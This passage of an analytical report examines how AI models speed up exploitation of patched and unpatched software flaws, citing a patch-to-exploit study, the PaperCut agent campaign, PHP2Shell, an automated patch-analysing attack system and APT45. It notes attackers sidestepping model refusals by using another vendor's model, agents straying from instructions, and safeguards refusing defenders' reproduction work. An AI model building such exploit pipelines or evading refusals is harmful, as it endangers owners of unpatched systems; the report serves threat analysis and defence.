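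Writing the exploit is only one step of an attack, but Xiao and colleagues argue that a shortage of skilled people has historically held this step back more than any other. Removing that obstacle adds little risk where a good exploit is already public, and they do not report how many of the 39 flaws had one. Probably few did, since Householder and colleagues found public exploits for 4% of the catalogue as a whole.

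Finally, all eight people on the study work for Anthropic, which makes the models. The company has some stake in the finding, because it had cited Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits as a main reason for releasing it only to selected organisations. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues repeated that reason in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026), two weeks before the June study appeared. But a working exploit is unusually hard to fake, and the team reran each Windows exploit on a fresh machine and used another model to look for cheating.

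### Independent reactions and later results

No outside group seems to have repeated the study, which is unsurprising because few people could use the main model. Several independent researchers have published related evidence, most of which supports Anthropic's finding about the direction of change.

Heelan (2026) had predicted something similar in January, in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. Heelan, who works independently of the AI companies, argued that AI can take over a task on an industrial scale when a model can search for solutions without human help and a machine can check quickly and accurately whether a solution works. Exploit writing meets the second condition almost perfectly, because an exploit either gives control or it doesn't. In Heelan's experiments, Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seemed able to do the searching, but Heelan wondered how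 they would cope with something as large as Firefox. Five months later, Xiao and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 triggered two of the 18 Firefox flaws and exploited none, while newer models got further.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview three days after the June study came out. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki (2026), Epoch AI judged that the model's improvement in exploit writing was real and large, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was much less sure that the model had improved the discovery of new flaws in practice.

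Models other than Anthropic's restricted ones can also write exploits. Forescout, a security company, reported that half of the models in its latest tests could write working exploits on their own, whereas 93% of those it tried a year earlier had failed at exploit development. The two strongest were Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. These results are weaker evidence about patches, because Forescout sells protection against attacks and its tests did not start from fixes. But Forescout tested models that anyone could get, while the June study's best results came from restricted models.

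Anthropic reports in its system card for the September 2026 models that Claude Mythos 5.1 is well ahead of Claude Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests, including ExploitGym and the older Firefox test that the blog criticised. The Windows result of 8 out of 21 therefore likely understates what the best models can do now, although nobody has published a rerun on the same fixes.

Attackers using AI may not need a published fix. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist who heard roughly what an undisclosed flaw in open-source software was about. His AI agents found the flaw from that alone, well before a patch was available. This is one skilled person's account of one flaw. Embargoes depend on the few people who know about a flaw not revealing anything about it, so if his experience is typical, they will protect users less than they used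 to.

The most direct confirmation came in November 2026, when *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reported that Google had discovered an AI system designed to analyse fixes and generate exploits from them. Google's researchers found it on a machine that the attackers had left exposed, according to *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026). The system monitored popular web applications for security updates, identified what each one repaired, and launched the resulting exploits automatically. Attackers are already trying what Xiao and colleagues did in the laboratory, and they are doing so on software that is open to the internet, which the June study left out.

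## Has AI help changed real attacks on known flaws?

Investigators had caught attackers using AI on known flaws before Google's discovery. The best documented case began on 31 August 2026, when an attacker used AI agents against PaperCut, a program organisations use to manage printing, and broke into at least 440 servers within three days. In other cases, the evidence of AI use ranges from strong to non-existent. The evidence that AI increased the harm is weaker in every case, because attackers were breaking into large numbers of unpatched machines long before they had AI.

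| Case (2026) | Evidence that the attackers used AI | Time since the fix | Reported harm | What AI mainly added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean group APT45, reported in May | The group's requests to an AI model | Unclear | Unclear | Breadth |
| PaperCut campaign, August and September | Agents' notes and tools on the attacker's server | 4 days | 440 servers at 395 organisations | Scale and some speed |
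| PHP attacks, October | None | Began 4 days before the fix | 24 firewalls and a network linked to the US government | Nothing shown |
| Patch-analysing system, reported in November | The system itself | Unclear | Real attacks, extent unclear | Speed and possibly breadth |

### The PaperCut campaign

GreyNoise, a company that watches attacks through a worldwide network of sensors, reported the campaign in September. Accounts differ on whether the two PaperCut flaws were zero-days, but GreyNoise's timeline shows that they were N-days for this attacker. PaperCut published its advisory on 27 August, and the attacker, who probably speaks Russian, started four days later by downloading the advisory and the repaired software.

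Someone else seems to have used the same flaws as zero-days. *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) reports that PaperCut confirmed attacks in late August, when it released emergency patches. If the flaws were zero-days, an average like Mandiant's would leave out the later attacks, as with the SharePoint flaw. Those later attacks were on 440 servers that prompt patching could have protected.

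The attacker broke into the first real target, in Australia, just under four hours after starting work, and had full control of that organisation's network about two hours later. The next morning hundreds of AI agents began the main campaign. They got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of 2 September the attacker had compromised 440 servers in 48 countries, belonging to 395 organisations that GreyNoise could identify and some that it could not. Educational organisations accounted for 204 of the servers, which GreyNoise attributes to PaperCut's customer base.

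For most victims, the damage seems to have stopped early. The attacker collected login details from 280 of the servers but took full control of the network at only 12 organisations, about 3%. Eight of those 12 takeovers happened in the first hour of the main campaign. GreyNoise attributes the later delays to the attacker's failure to follow up, so the attacker apparently gained access to more networks than they had time to exploit. Nobody knows what the attacker wanted the access for. In The Hacker News' *PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances* (2026), Nevan Beal of the security company Blackpoint Cyber said that the methods were consistent with gaining access for later use, but that the company could not confirm whether the attacker sells it to other criminals.

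The evidence that AI was involved comes from the attacker's server, part of which anyone on the internet could read. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes notes found there that were written from the viewpoint of an assistant working for a user and listed finished tasks, problems and next steps. GreyNoise identified the model as one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The attacker ran it through OpenAI's agent software but did not use OpenAI's models, so any refusals built into those models had no effect.

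A person stayed in charge throughout, though the agents did not always follow instructions. The agents once asked for permission to continue, and another time the user interrupted a long scan. The attacker had listed 28 countries to avoid, but GreyNoise's figures show 20 compromised servers in eight of them, including China and Kazakhstan. GreyNoise treats these as cases of agents departing from their instructions, but Blackpoint found that the list changed during the campaign, which may explain some of these cases.

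An ordinary program that contacts many servers at once could also have produced the 26-second figure that made headlines. Blackpoint concluded that the techniques were familiar and that AI's strongest effect was to reduce the human effort involved. AI helped write and debug the tools, track hundreds of targets and sort failed attacks for retrying. A summary dated 1 September listed 291 targets where the attack had failed at some stage. GreyNoise counted a little over 223 compromised servers that night and 440 the next afternoon. Repeated attempts probably account for part of the rise.

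This attacker would probably have attacked something even without AI. Since early July, GreyNoise had tracked attacks from the same internet address on equipment and software from five other suppliers, and the list of countries to avoid came from earlier campaigns. The attacker was therefore not a beginner, although AI may have helped with the earlier attacks too.

The faster owners were patching, the more the attacker gained from the time AI saved. Suppose the attacker would have needed an extra week without AI. If owners patched half of the remaining servers every 43 days, as in the earlier calculation, the number of vulnerable servers would have fallen by about 11% in that week (1 − 2^(−7/43)), and the attacker would have lost about 47 of the 440. If the emergency notice had led owners to patch half of the remaining servers every week, the attacker would have lost 220.

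Neither figure includes the labour that AI saved. One person working by hand might have managed only a few dozen servers, in which case AI accounts for most of the 440. But rival attackers already had exploits for the same flaws and might have reached many of these servers themselves. AI could plausibly have added anywhere from a few dozen to several hundred victims.

### The PHP attacks

PHP is the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. In August 2026, an audit that OpenAI paid for used an AI model to show that attackers could exploit two old flaws in it, now nicknamed PHP2Shell. The maintainers planned a coordinated release, but details leaked, and they shipped the fixes on 21 October, according to Riley (2026), *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*. One of the decoy servers Amazon runs to attract attackers had already recorded an attempt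 on 17 October. More attempts followed in the hours before the release, and Amazon suspects that more than one attacker made them.

The flaws were zero-days when those early attackers used them but had become N-days by the time the many others followed. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and hundreds of thousands within two hours. The count had reached the millions by late that evening. New demonstration code appeared within hours of the fix, and attackers tried it on Amazon's decoys almost at once. Amazon concluded that organisations should measure their patching times in hours.

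CJ Moses, chief information security officer of Amazon Integrated Security, wrote that it was unclear how the first attacker got the information. Amazon's summary of its findings does not attribute the attempts to AI. The proven use of AI in this case was the audit. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that frontier AI found the problem before attackers did.

An attacker could have used AI to turn a leaked hint into an exploit, much as Madhavapeddy's agents found an undisclosed flaw from a rough description. But the leak may have contained enough detail for a skilled person to write the exploit without AI. AI isn't needed to explain the surge after the announcement either, since anyone can copy published code and send it to thousands of addresses.

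Most of the attempts failed. By 22 October the security company Defiant had blocked more than 74,000 attempts on the roughly five million WordPress sites it protects, and had not seen a confirmed break-in. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted 209,276 attempts from 414 internet addresses by 28 October. The first success against one of GreyNoise's deliberately vulnerable decoys came that day, almost a week after the flaws became public, and GreyNoise had recorded two successes in all.

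Many of the attempts probably never reached a vulnerable machine, so two in 209,276 is not a success rate. But if AI had already made a reliable exploit available to everyone, attackers using some of those 414 addresses should have succeeded sooner. Some harm did follow. On 28 October, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls in an operation against targets in four countries, and had broken into a network linked to the US government.

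### An automatic reader of fixes

The patch-analysing system that Google disclosed on 16 November is stronger evidence, because investigators found the system itself. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) and *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) both stress that no human took part in turning updates into exploits. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers had used the system in real attacks.

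The case establishes that attackers have the capability and are using it, but it gives little indication of how many victims this added. Judging the harm would require knowing how soon a working exploit followed each update, how many of the exploits worked and how many sites they compromised. Google also has a product to sell, and its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announces the findings together with the company's own AI defence service.

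Such a system saves time because it can start work when an update appears, without waiting for someone to notice it. Its ability to try every fix could matter more, since a person choosing which one to study will pick one for a popular product. As the illustrative calculation showed, exploiting a neglected flaw can add far more exposure than speeding up an exploit, and VulnCheck's figures for 2026 suggest that WordPress add-ons alone contain many such flaws.

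Mosk suggests that attackers' limited capacity keeps new exploits from leading to more exploited flaws. Software that launches its own exploits, like this system, loosens that limit at the break-in stage. Attackers still need time to profit from each victim, as the PaperCut campaign showed, so total harm may grow more slowly than the number of break-ins.

### North Korean work on many flaws at once

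In May 2026 Google reported that APT45, a North Korean group, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse different CVE entries and check whether demonstration exploits worked. Google judged that the resulting collection of exploits "would be impractical to manage without AI assistance." The report also covers other state-backed groups, and according to SiliconANGLE (2026), groups in China, North Korea and Russia were using AI at every stage of their attacks.

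This is good evidence that the group used AI, since Google saw the requests, but weaker evidence that AI added harm. The group sent many similar requests, so its thousands of prompts may not have covered thousands of flaws. It also may not have used every exploit it collected, since most flaws with public exploit code have no recorded attacks.

The main effect here is that AI let APT45 study more flaws. A state-backed group with trained staff could presumably have studied the most valuable ones without AI, so AI mainly helped with the less valuable ones. Google's claim that the work would be "impractical" without AI is a plausible judgement about labour, but Google had no comparison with what the group managed before. Attacks by APT45 on flaws that no other group had bothered to exploit would be better evidence that AI added to its abilities.

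John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told SiliconANGLE that for every zero-day his team can trace to AI, "there are probably many more out there." He is estimating cases the team cannot see, and they involve unknown flaws, so his remark should not count as evidence about attacks on known ones.

### How the PaperCut attacks compare with earlier ones

Mass attacks on recently disclosed flaws, such as WannaCry and the attacks on Microsoft Exchange, were common before attackers had capable AI. Attackers had also targeted PaperCut before. *Analyzing Post-Exploitation on Papercut Servers* (Lister, 2023) describes what attackers did after breaking into PaperCut servers, and GreyNoise notes that earlier break-ins of this kind led to extortion.

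More recent attacks have also been fast without any reported use of AI. React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software, became public on 3 December 2025, and Amazon saw groups linked to the Chinese state trying to exploit it within hours. Amazon's summary does not mention AI. The groups may have used it, since capable models were on sale by then, but their speed alone does not show whether they did.

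The PaperCut campaign was unusual because one operator, starting with an empty workspace, produced a working exploit in an afternoon and ran a campaign against hundreds of organisations over the next two days. Its size and the four days between fix and attack were not unusual. Groups with several specialists could already run such campaigns. If many single operators can now do so, the number of campaigns should rise. That would fit the doubling of N-day exploitation that Google Threat Intelligence Group measured in 2026, though other causes could also explain it.

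### Proved and inferred AI use

The strongest evidence of AI use is material the attackers produced themselves. Investigators had such material for PaperCut and the patch-analysing system, and Amazon obtained something similar by luck. Between 3 October and 5 November, its decoys received requests from agents running on ARTEX, an open-source program that directs AI agents to test networks for weaknesses. Moses reports that the requests included the agents' stored memory of attack campaigns, which Amazon could read.

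An AI company can also see what its customers ask, as Google did with APT45. These records show what a group wanted and when, but rarely whether an attack followed. They also cover only that company's models, so they can miss a campaign like that of the PaperCut attacker, who used a different company's model.

Behaviour is the weakest basis for attributing an attack to AI. *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (Boero, 2026) reports that Amazon saw an attempted break-in on one of its decoys that lasted 12.7 minutes and contained no typing errors, and attributed it to an AI agent working almost alone. Speed and accurate typing alone would be poor grounds for that conclusion, because an ordinary script is also fast and never mistypes.

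The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), whose title uses the US government's current name for AI, offers a better test. It lists faster decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered login details as common signs of AI agents. A simple script repeats the same step whatever the reply, so adapting to failure points more clearly to an agent. But this sign is not conclusive. The PaperCut attacker's tools sorted failed targets by cause and retried them automatically, and a defender watching from outside would have struggled to tell that from an agent adapting.

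The timing of an attack relative to disclosure is even weaker evidence of AI use. In the PHP case, an attack came four days before the fix, which suggests a leak or independent discovery, and either could happen with or without AI.

The proven cases are also unrepresentative. The PaperCut attacker and the operators of the patch-analysing system left their machines open to inspection, and the ARTEX users' agents gave their notes to a decoy. More careful attackers who use AI will seldom appear in such reports, so the known cases must understate how common AI use is. But they may overstate how much AI matters in a typical attack, because security companies have more reason to publish a campaign run by hundreds of agents than one in which someone asked a chatbot to correct a script.

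### More attackers, or busier ones?

The PaperCut and APT45 cases both involve attackers who were already active. Most evidence that AI creates new attackers comes from attacks that did not depend on known flaws. In early 2026 Moses described a Russian-speaking criminal with limited skills who used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. Amazon saw no exploitation of flaws in the firewalls. CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says* reports that the attacker did try known flaws in backup software once inside, but moved on to easier victims when a network was well defended. Moses concluded that the advantage lay in "efficiency and scale, not in deeper technical skill."

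That case suggests that AI enabled someone to do much more damage than they otherwise would have, but it supports only limited conclusions about N-days. An attacker who gives up on well-defended networks is unlikely to finish a difficult exploit, even with help from the models of early 2026. The PaperCut attacker did finish one about six months later, but had both a newer model and more experience, so it is hard to say which made the difference.

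ARTEX may be changing this. The FBI warned on 13 November that the tool lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once, and that some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*). The warning covers intrusions in general, so it does not show how many began with a known flaw. The FBI also says that the tool's users include states, whose hackers are already experienced, as well as criminals.

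The developer of ARTEX, a Chinese security engineer, published it in August, denied responsibility for crimes committed with it and eventually removed it from GitHub. The FBI says that copies, modified versions and a commercial edition are still circulating. Counting the new attackers among its users would require knowing which of them had carried out attacks before August, and an agent's notes seldom record that.

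## Is AI help more dangerous with known flaws or with unknown ones?

The PaperCut attacker and APT45 used AI on flaws that were already public. AI can also help an attacker find a flaw that nobody has reported. For any single flaw, this is worse because the victims have no update to install, but across all flaws, help with known ones probably adds more harm today because many more attackers can use it. The two risks are hard to separate, because defenders publish many of the unknown flaws that AI finds, and each then becomes a known flaw on every machine without the update.

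### How the two kinds of flaw compare

| Question | Known flaw with a fix | Unknown flaw |
|---|---|---|
| How hard is the task without AI? | Days to weeks of skilled work, or a download if exploit code is public | Few groups manage it |
| Do defenders have a remedy? | Yes, installing the fix | No fix, only general defences such as firewalls |
| How many systems are exposed? | Those without the fix, a number that shrinks over time | Every system that runs the software |
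| How many attackers can use the result? | Anyone who can write or obtain an exploit | The finder, and whoever the finder shares it with |
| How long does it stay useful? | Months, or years on neglected systems | Until someone else finds the flaw or notices the attacks |

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's annual count, lists 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Historically, only the best-resourced groups had such exploits, and they guarded them closely. Google attributed at least ten of the 2025 zero-days to Chinese-linked espionage groups and only nine to criminals seeking money. Companies that sell spyware to governments, and their customers, used more than the traditional state espionage groups did. An AI that finds unknown flaws would therefore give most criminals a capability they have never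 had.

Far more people have access to known flaws than to unknown ones, but turning a known flaw into an exploit has usually taken a skilled researcher days to weeks, according to Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026).

The earlier example of 10,000 machines allows a rough comparison of exposure. An exploit that exists on the day the fix comes out leads to about 620,000 machine-days of exposure while owners patch. If an attacker was secretly using the flaw for *a* days before that, all 10,000 machines were already exposed, which adds 10,000 × *a* machine-days. After 62 days of secret use, the added exposure equals all the exposure that follows the fix. At 312 days, the average that Bilge and Dumitraş found, it is about five times as large.

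But attackers usually use a zero-day sparingly, because every attack may reveal it. If each exposed machine is attacked more than five times as often once the flaw is public, most of the harm comes after the fix, even in the 312-day case. Bilge and Dumitraş found that attacks on some flaws grew by far more than that. If AI found the zero-day for an attacker, though, the later attacks may also count as uplift, because without that discovery the flaw might not have been disclosed for others to exploit.

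### What AI has found so far

In the weeks before 7 April 2026, Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The developers have fixed both.

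Carlini and colleagues ran about a thousand searches on OpenBSD for less than $20,000. The searches also produced several dozen other findings, so each finding cost a few hundred dollars. A finding is much less than an attack, though. The OpenBSD flaw only crashes the machine, and the team thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit. In other cases Mythos Preview went further, for example by combining several Linux flaws to take complete control of a computer.

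Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. They worked for the model's developer and presumably had expert colleagues nearby, so they don't represent novice criminals well. But the anecdote weakens the assumption that only skilled attackers would benefit from AI help with unknown flaws.

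Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second login check after a password, in a popular tool for managing computer systems, but it worked only for someone who already had a valid login. Criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and thinks it may have stopped the attack. The criminals' mistakes in implementing the exploit probably also hindered them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

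Google's evidence is the code, which contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. These traces are good evidence that AI wrote the code but weaker evidence that it found the flaw. Google has high confidence that AI helped with both. It notes that the flaw was a mistaken assumption in the program's logic, a type of error that language models are good at spotting and ordinary scanners tend to miss.

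### How often attackers use AI-found flaws

VulnCheck has the best data on what happens after AI finds a flaw. It combined its own record of Anthropic's disclosures with a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, and counted 1,061 published flaws that their finders credited to AI-assisted discovery. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%. The ratio of newly exploited flaws to new CVE entries in the first half of 2026 was 1.4%, so VulnCheck found no sign that AI-found flaws are more likely to be exploited than others. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports the view of the VulnCheck researcher who wrote the study that AI is so far helping vulnerability research more than exploitation.

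The comparison is a little unfair, because the 1.4% includes attacks on flaws published in earlier years. If most of the AI-found flaws are recent, attackers may be using them slightly more often than other flaws of the same age. That may be because researchers point AI at important software. With only 14 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%, so the difference may also be due to chance.

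The bigger limitation is that the 1.3% covers only flaws that researchers reported. Criminals do not publish their discoveries or credit their tools, so the figure measures how dangerous AI discovery is when the finder tells the maker, not how often AI finds zero-days for attackers.

VulnCheck looked at Anthropic's findings separately. Of the 23,019 the company announced, 126 had become CVE entries by July, and attackers had used one. VulnCheck concludes that the danger has been overhyped. It notes that Anthropic had not updated its public list of findings since launching it in May, although more than 150 had passed their disclosure deadlines.

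The low count may instead mean that people can't check and fix flaws as fast as AI finds them. In April, Carlini and colleagues said that more than 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched. If many of these are genuine, thousands of flaws are described only in private reports, and users are safe from them only while nobody else finds them. Carlini and colleagues had reason to think many were genuine, because outside experts who reviewed 198 reports agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases.

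### Which kind of help adds more?

One reason to worry more about known flaws is that the fix shows an attacker where to look. The June 2026 patch experiments give an idea of how much a strong model can do with that information. The attacker can also choose from tens of thousands of flaws published each year, with severity ratings, and then look for the many owners who have not patched. Less skilled attackers benefit most, since they don't need the patience to search unfamiliar code or the money to buy a secret exploit. Google's September totals support this view only weakly, since they imply that N-days account for slightly more than half of the recent rise in exploited flaws.

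Patching quickly, however, does not protect against an unknown flaw. In 2025, criminals claiming a link to CL0P, an extortion brand, attacked users of Oracle's business software. According to Charrier and colleagues, they were using at least one zero-day by 9 August, weeks before a patch existed, and later sent extortion emails to executives at numerous organisations. Google's account of the campaign does not mention AI. The campaign shows how much damage criminals seeking many victims can do with a single zero-day.

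Attackers also already have plenty of help with known flaws. Each of the 50 flaws that VulnCheck ranked as the most routinely targeted in 2025 had at least 20 working public exploits, according to MalwareTips' *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* (2026), so an AI that writes another adds almost nothing. This argument is strong for the most popular flaws but doesn't extend to neglected ones.

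I think the answer depends on how many neglected known flaws are worth attacking. If there are many, AI can easily supply exploits for them, and its help with known flaws adds more harm. If there are few, the zero-days that ordinary criminals could not previously find would matter more. Mosk's finding that extra public exploits did not visibly increase the number of flaws under attack is some evidence that there are few. But it comes from the early months of capable models and from flaws at a small group of large companies.

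Both kinds of attack also require an exploit, and Cheng and colleagues were more worried by Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits than by its ability to find flaws. Before that model, AI was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times in the same test. The earlier imbalance favoured defenders, because a software maker can repair a flaw without knowing how to exploit it. A model that is good at both finding and exploiting flaws makes known and unknown flaws more dangerous.

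### From unknown to known in a week

AI can use known flaws to find unknown ones, and it probably did so with BeyondTrust's software, which lets a company's support staff control computers remotely. In late January 2026, AI agents belonging to the security company Hacktron found that anyone could run commands on some BeyondTrust servers without logging in. *Pre-auth RCE in BeyondTrust* (Jaiswal and Pedhapati, 2026) says the agents used variant analysis, which means searching for flaws related to known ones. The new flaw, CVE-2026-1731, is a variant of one linked to a Chinese state-backed break-in at the US Treasury Department in 2024, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026).

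According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerability affecting BeyondTrust* (2026), BeyondTrust repaired the servers it runs for customers by 2 February and published an advisory on 6 February. Hacktron counted about 11,000 systems reachable from the internet. Customers ran some 8,500 of these themselves, and those stayed vulnerable until they were patched. Somebody published a proof of concept on 10 February, four days after the advisory, and GreyNoise saw attack attempts within 24 hours, according to SecurityWeek's *BeyondTrust Vulnerability Targeted by Hackers Within 24 Hours of PoC Release* (2026). PUPUWEB's *How critical is the BeyondTrust CVE-2026-1731 vulnerability for your organization* (2026) dates the first attempts to 10 February, about eight days after BeyondTrust released the patch.

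Someone may have exploited the BeyondTrust flaw even earlier. Particle News' *CISA flags BeyondTrust RCE as used in ransomware attacks* (2026) reports that BeyondTrust later acknowledged activity dating back to 31 January. If that activity was an attack, the flaw was briefly a zero-day, although Intel 471's *CVE-2026-1731* (2026) had earlier reported that it was not.

Intel 471 says an exploit appeared quickly because technical analysis had been published and the flaw was simple. None of these accounts mentions attackers using AI. GreyNoise traced 86% of the early reconnaissance it saw to one internet address that had been scanning for weaknesses since 2023. About two weeks after the advisory, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks knew of about a dozen confirmed or very likely break-ins, and criminals later used the flaw in ransomware attacks. AI's contribution to this harm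 was in discovering the flaw.

That does not make the discovery harmful overall, because state-backed hackers had already exploited a related flaw and might have found this one themselves, before any owner had a patch. Whether the discovery did more good than harm depends on how likely an attacker was to find the flaw first. As a rough estimate from the 10,000-machine example, if an attacker finds a flaw and uses it secretly for 62 days before the fix, the total exposure is about 1.24 million machine-days, half of it before the fix. If defenders publish the flaw first, the probability that attackers use it is about 1.3%, and the exposure is at most 620,000 machine-days.

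Publishing therefore reduces expected exposure if the chance of an attacker finding the flaw exceeds about 0.65%. If the secret attacks do no harm, the threshold rises to 1.3%. These are averages, and a simple flaw in a widely exposed product, like BeyondTrust's, has a far higher chance than 1.3% of being attacked once it is public. Attackers are also more likely to find such a flaw.

The chance that two people will find the same flaw seems to be rising. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, wrote in a comment (wtarreau, 2026, *Significant raise of reports*) that the kernel's security team used to get two or three reports a week. In early 2026 it was getting five to ten a day, most of them correct. Every day some described a bug that somebody else had also found, which he said had never happened before. If defenders with similar tools keep finding the same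 flaws, attackers with those tools will find some of them too. An attacker with a secret flaw then has less time to use it before others find it, and delaying a fix becomes more dangerous for users.

### When a rumour is enough

An embargo relies on outsiders being unable to find a flaw while the maker works on the fix. An August 2026 account by Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, challenges this assumption. It concerns a flaw in an OCaml library for web software. The OCaml security team received the report on 11 August, developers made the proposed fix public on the 14th, and the repaired version came out on the 20th, according to *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026), an entry in OSV, a database of open-source flaws.

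Madhavapeddy, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), reported that within about ten minutes of the fix becoming visible, Madhavapeddy's website was receiving probes for that type of flaw. Madhavapeddy concluded that automated watchers were following public code. But scanners constantly probe websites for common flaws, so the timing could be a coincidence. If Madhavapeddy is right, attackers had six days to exploit the flaw revealed by the fix before users had a release to install, a shorter version of the Firefox delay.

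Madhavapeddy's other claim, that a rumour was enough for AI agents to find the flaw, is more serious, because the fix wouldn't need to be visible. *Bug Rumors → Exploits, Version Control DFIR, Agentic Worms*, an issue of the security newsletter tl;dr sec, reports that one model produced an exploit in less than a minute. The flaw was apparently a simple one, in open-source code that the tester knew well. Still, the CyberGym results also suggest that a hint helps, since a short description more than doubled the success rate of GPT-4.1, a much weaker model. A better test would give agents short descriptions of several dozen flaws, compare their results with those of agents that had only the code, and measure how vague a description could be before it stopped helping.

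If short hints are enough, Project Zero's practice of naming the affected product early reveals more than it used to, although a product name alone is a much vaguer hint than the one Madhavapeddy had. Long embargoes are most at risk. Wiz Research, which used AI to find one of the PHP flaws on 19 August, reported the flaws on 24 August, and the fix came out on 21 October, according to a timeline that Willison reproduces. The details leaked during the 58 days between the report and the fix.

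Valsorda (2026), an open-source maintainer, goes further, arguing that the premises of confidential reporting no longer hold. Maintainers promise researchers a quick response and public credit because researchers offer rare insight and keep quiet until the fix is ready. When AI can give anyone the same insight, one researcher's silence protects users less.

Madhavapeddy considered three ways to respond and found problems with each, according to tl;dr sec. Developers could prepare fixes in private, but doing so on GitHub cuts them off from their automated tests. They could release fixes continuously, as Google does with its Chrome browser, but a library, unlike Chrome, may be part of a hundred products that its developers don't control. Network companies could block attacks on the websites they serve, but open-source projects have no such network.

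Shorter embargoes would also demand more from people who are already overloaded. The maintainer of rclone, a file-copying program, wrote in a comment quoted by Willison that the project received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. About three-quarters contained something that needed attention. GitHub was taking three to four weeks to assign CVE numbers, up from two or three days, so rclone was publishing fixes without them. Owners who track updates by CVE number could easily miss those fixes. The PHP team took four weeks just to acknowledge Wiz's report.

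## Why do defenders reproduce known flaws, and what do they lose when AI refuses?

The disclosures that overload maintainers also reach everyone who runs the software. For each one, a security team has to work out whether the flaw affects its machines, how urgent the fix is and, later, whether the fix has worked. Published descriptions often don't answer these questions, so some teams reproduce the flaw in a test environment. AI can do much of this work cheaply, but AI companies' safeguards sometimes block the requests because attackers make very similar ones.

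Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, says it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026). An apparent flaw may be out of attackers' reach, depend on a rare configuration or not allow the action that the developers fear. Repeating the test after the update shows whether the fix works. Anley's argument is strongest for newly reported flaws. The software's maker has usually confirmed that a known flaw is real, and the owner of an affected system mainly needs to know whether it matters there.

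### What each task requires

| Defensive task | What it usually requires |
|---|---|
| Deciding which disclosures to deal with first | An explanation |
| Writing a detection rule | An explanation, and a sample of the attack to test the rule |
| Checking whether one's own configuration is exposed | An explanation, or a harmless trigger for more certainty |
| Checking that a fix works | A harmless trigger |
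| Testing versions that the maker no longer supports | A harmless trigger |
| Authorised penetration testing | A working exploit |

Defenders can do a lot with an explanation of a flaw. A team that knows which settings make the flaw reachable can check its own settings. Someone writing a detection rule, or signature, needs to know what the attack looks like in network traffic or on a disk. CrowdStrike, which sells security software, describes this work as specialised and often under-resourced in *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*. AI help with it could therefore be valuable, and the work rarely requires an exploit.

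Defenders check a fix by running a harmless trigger on an old copy of the software and on the updated one. If the trigger works only on the old copy, the fix has blocked that route of attack, although a closely related flaw may remain. The BeyondTrust flaw of 2026 was a variant of an earlier one.

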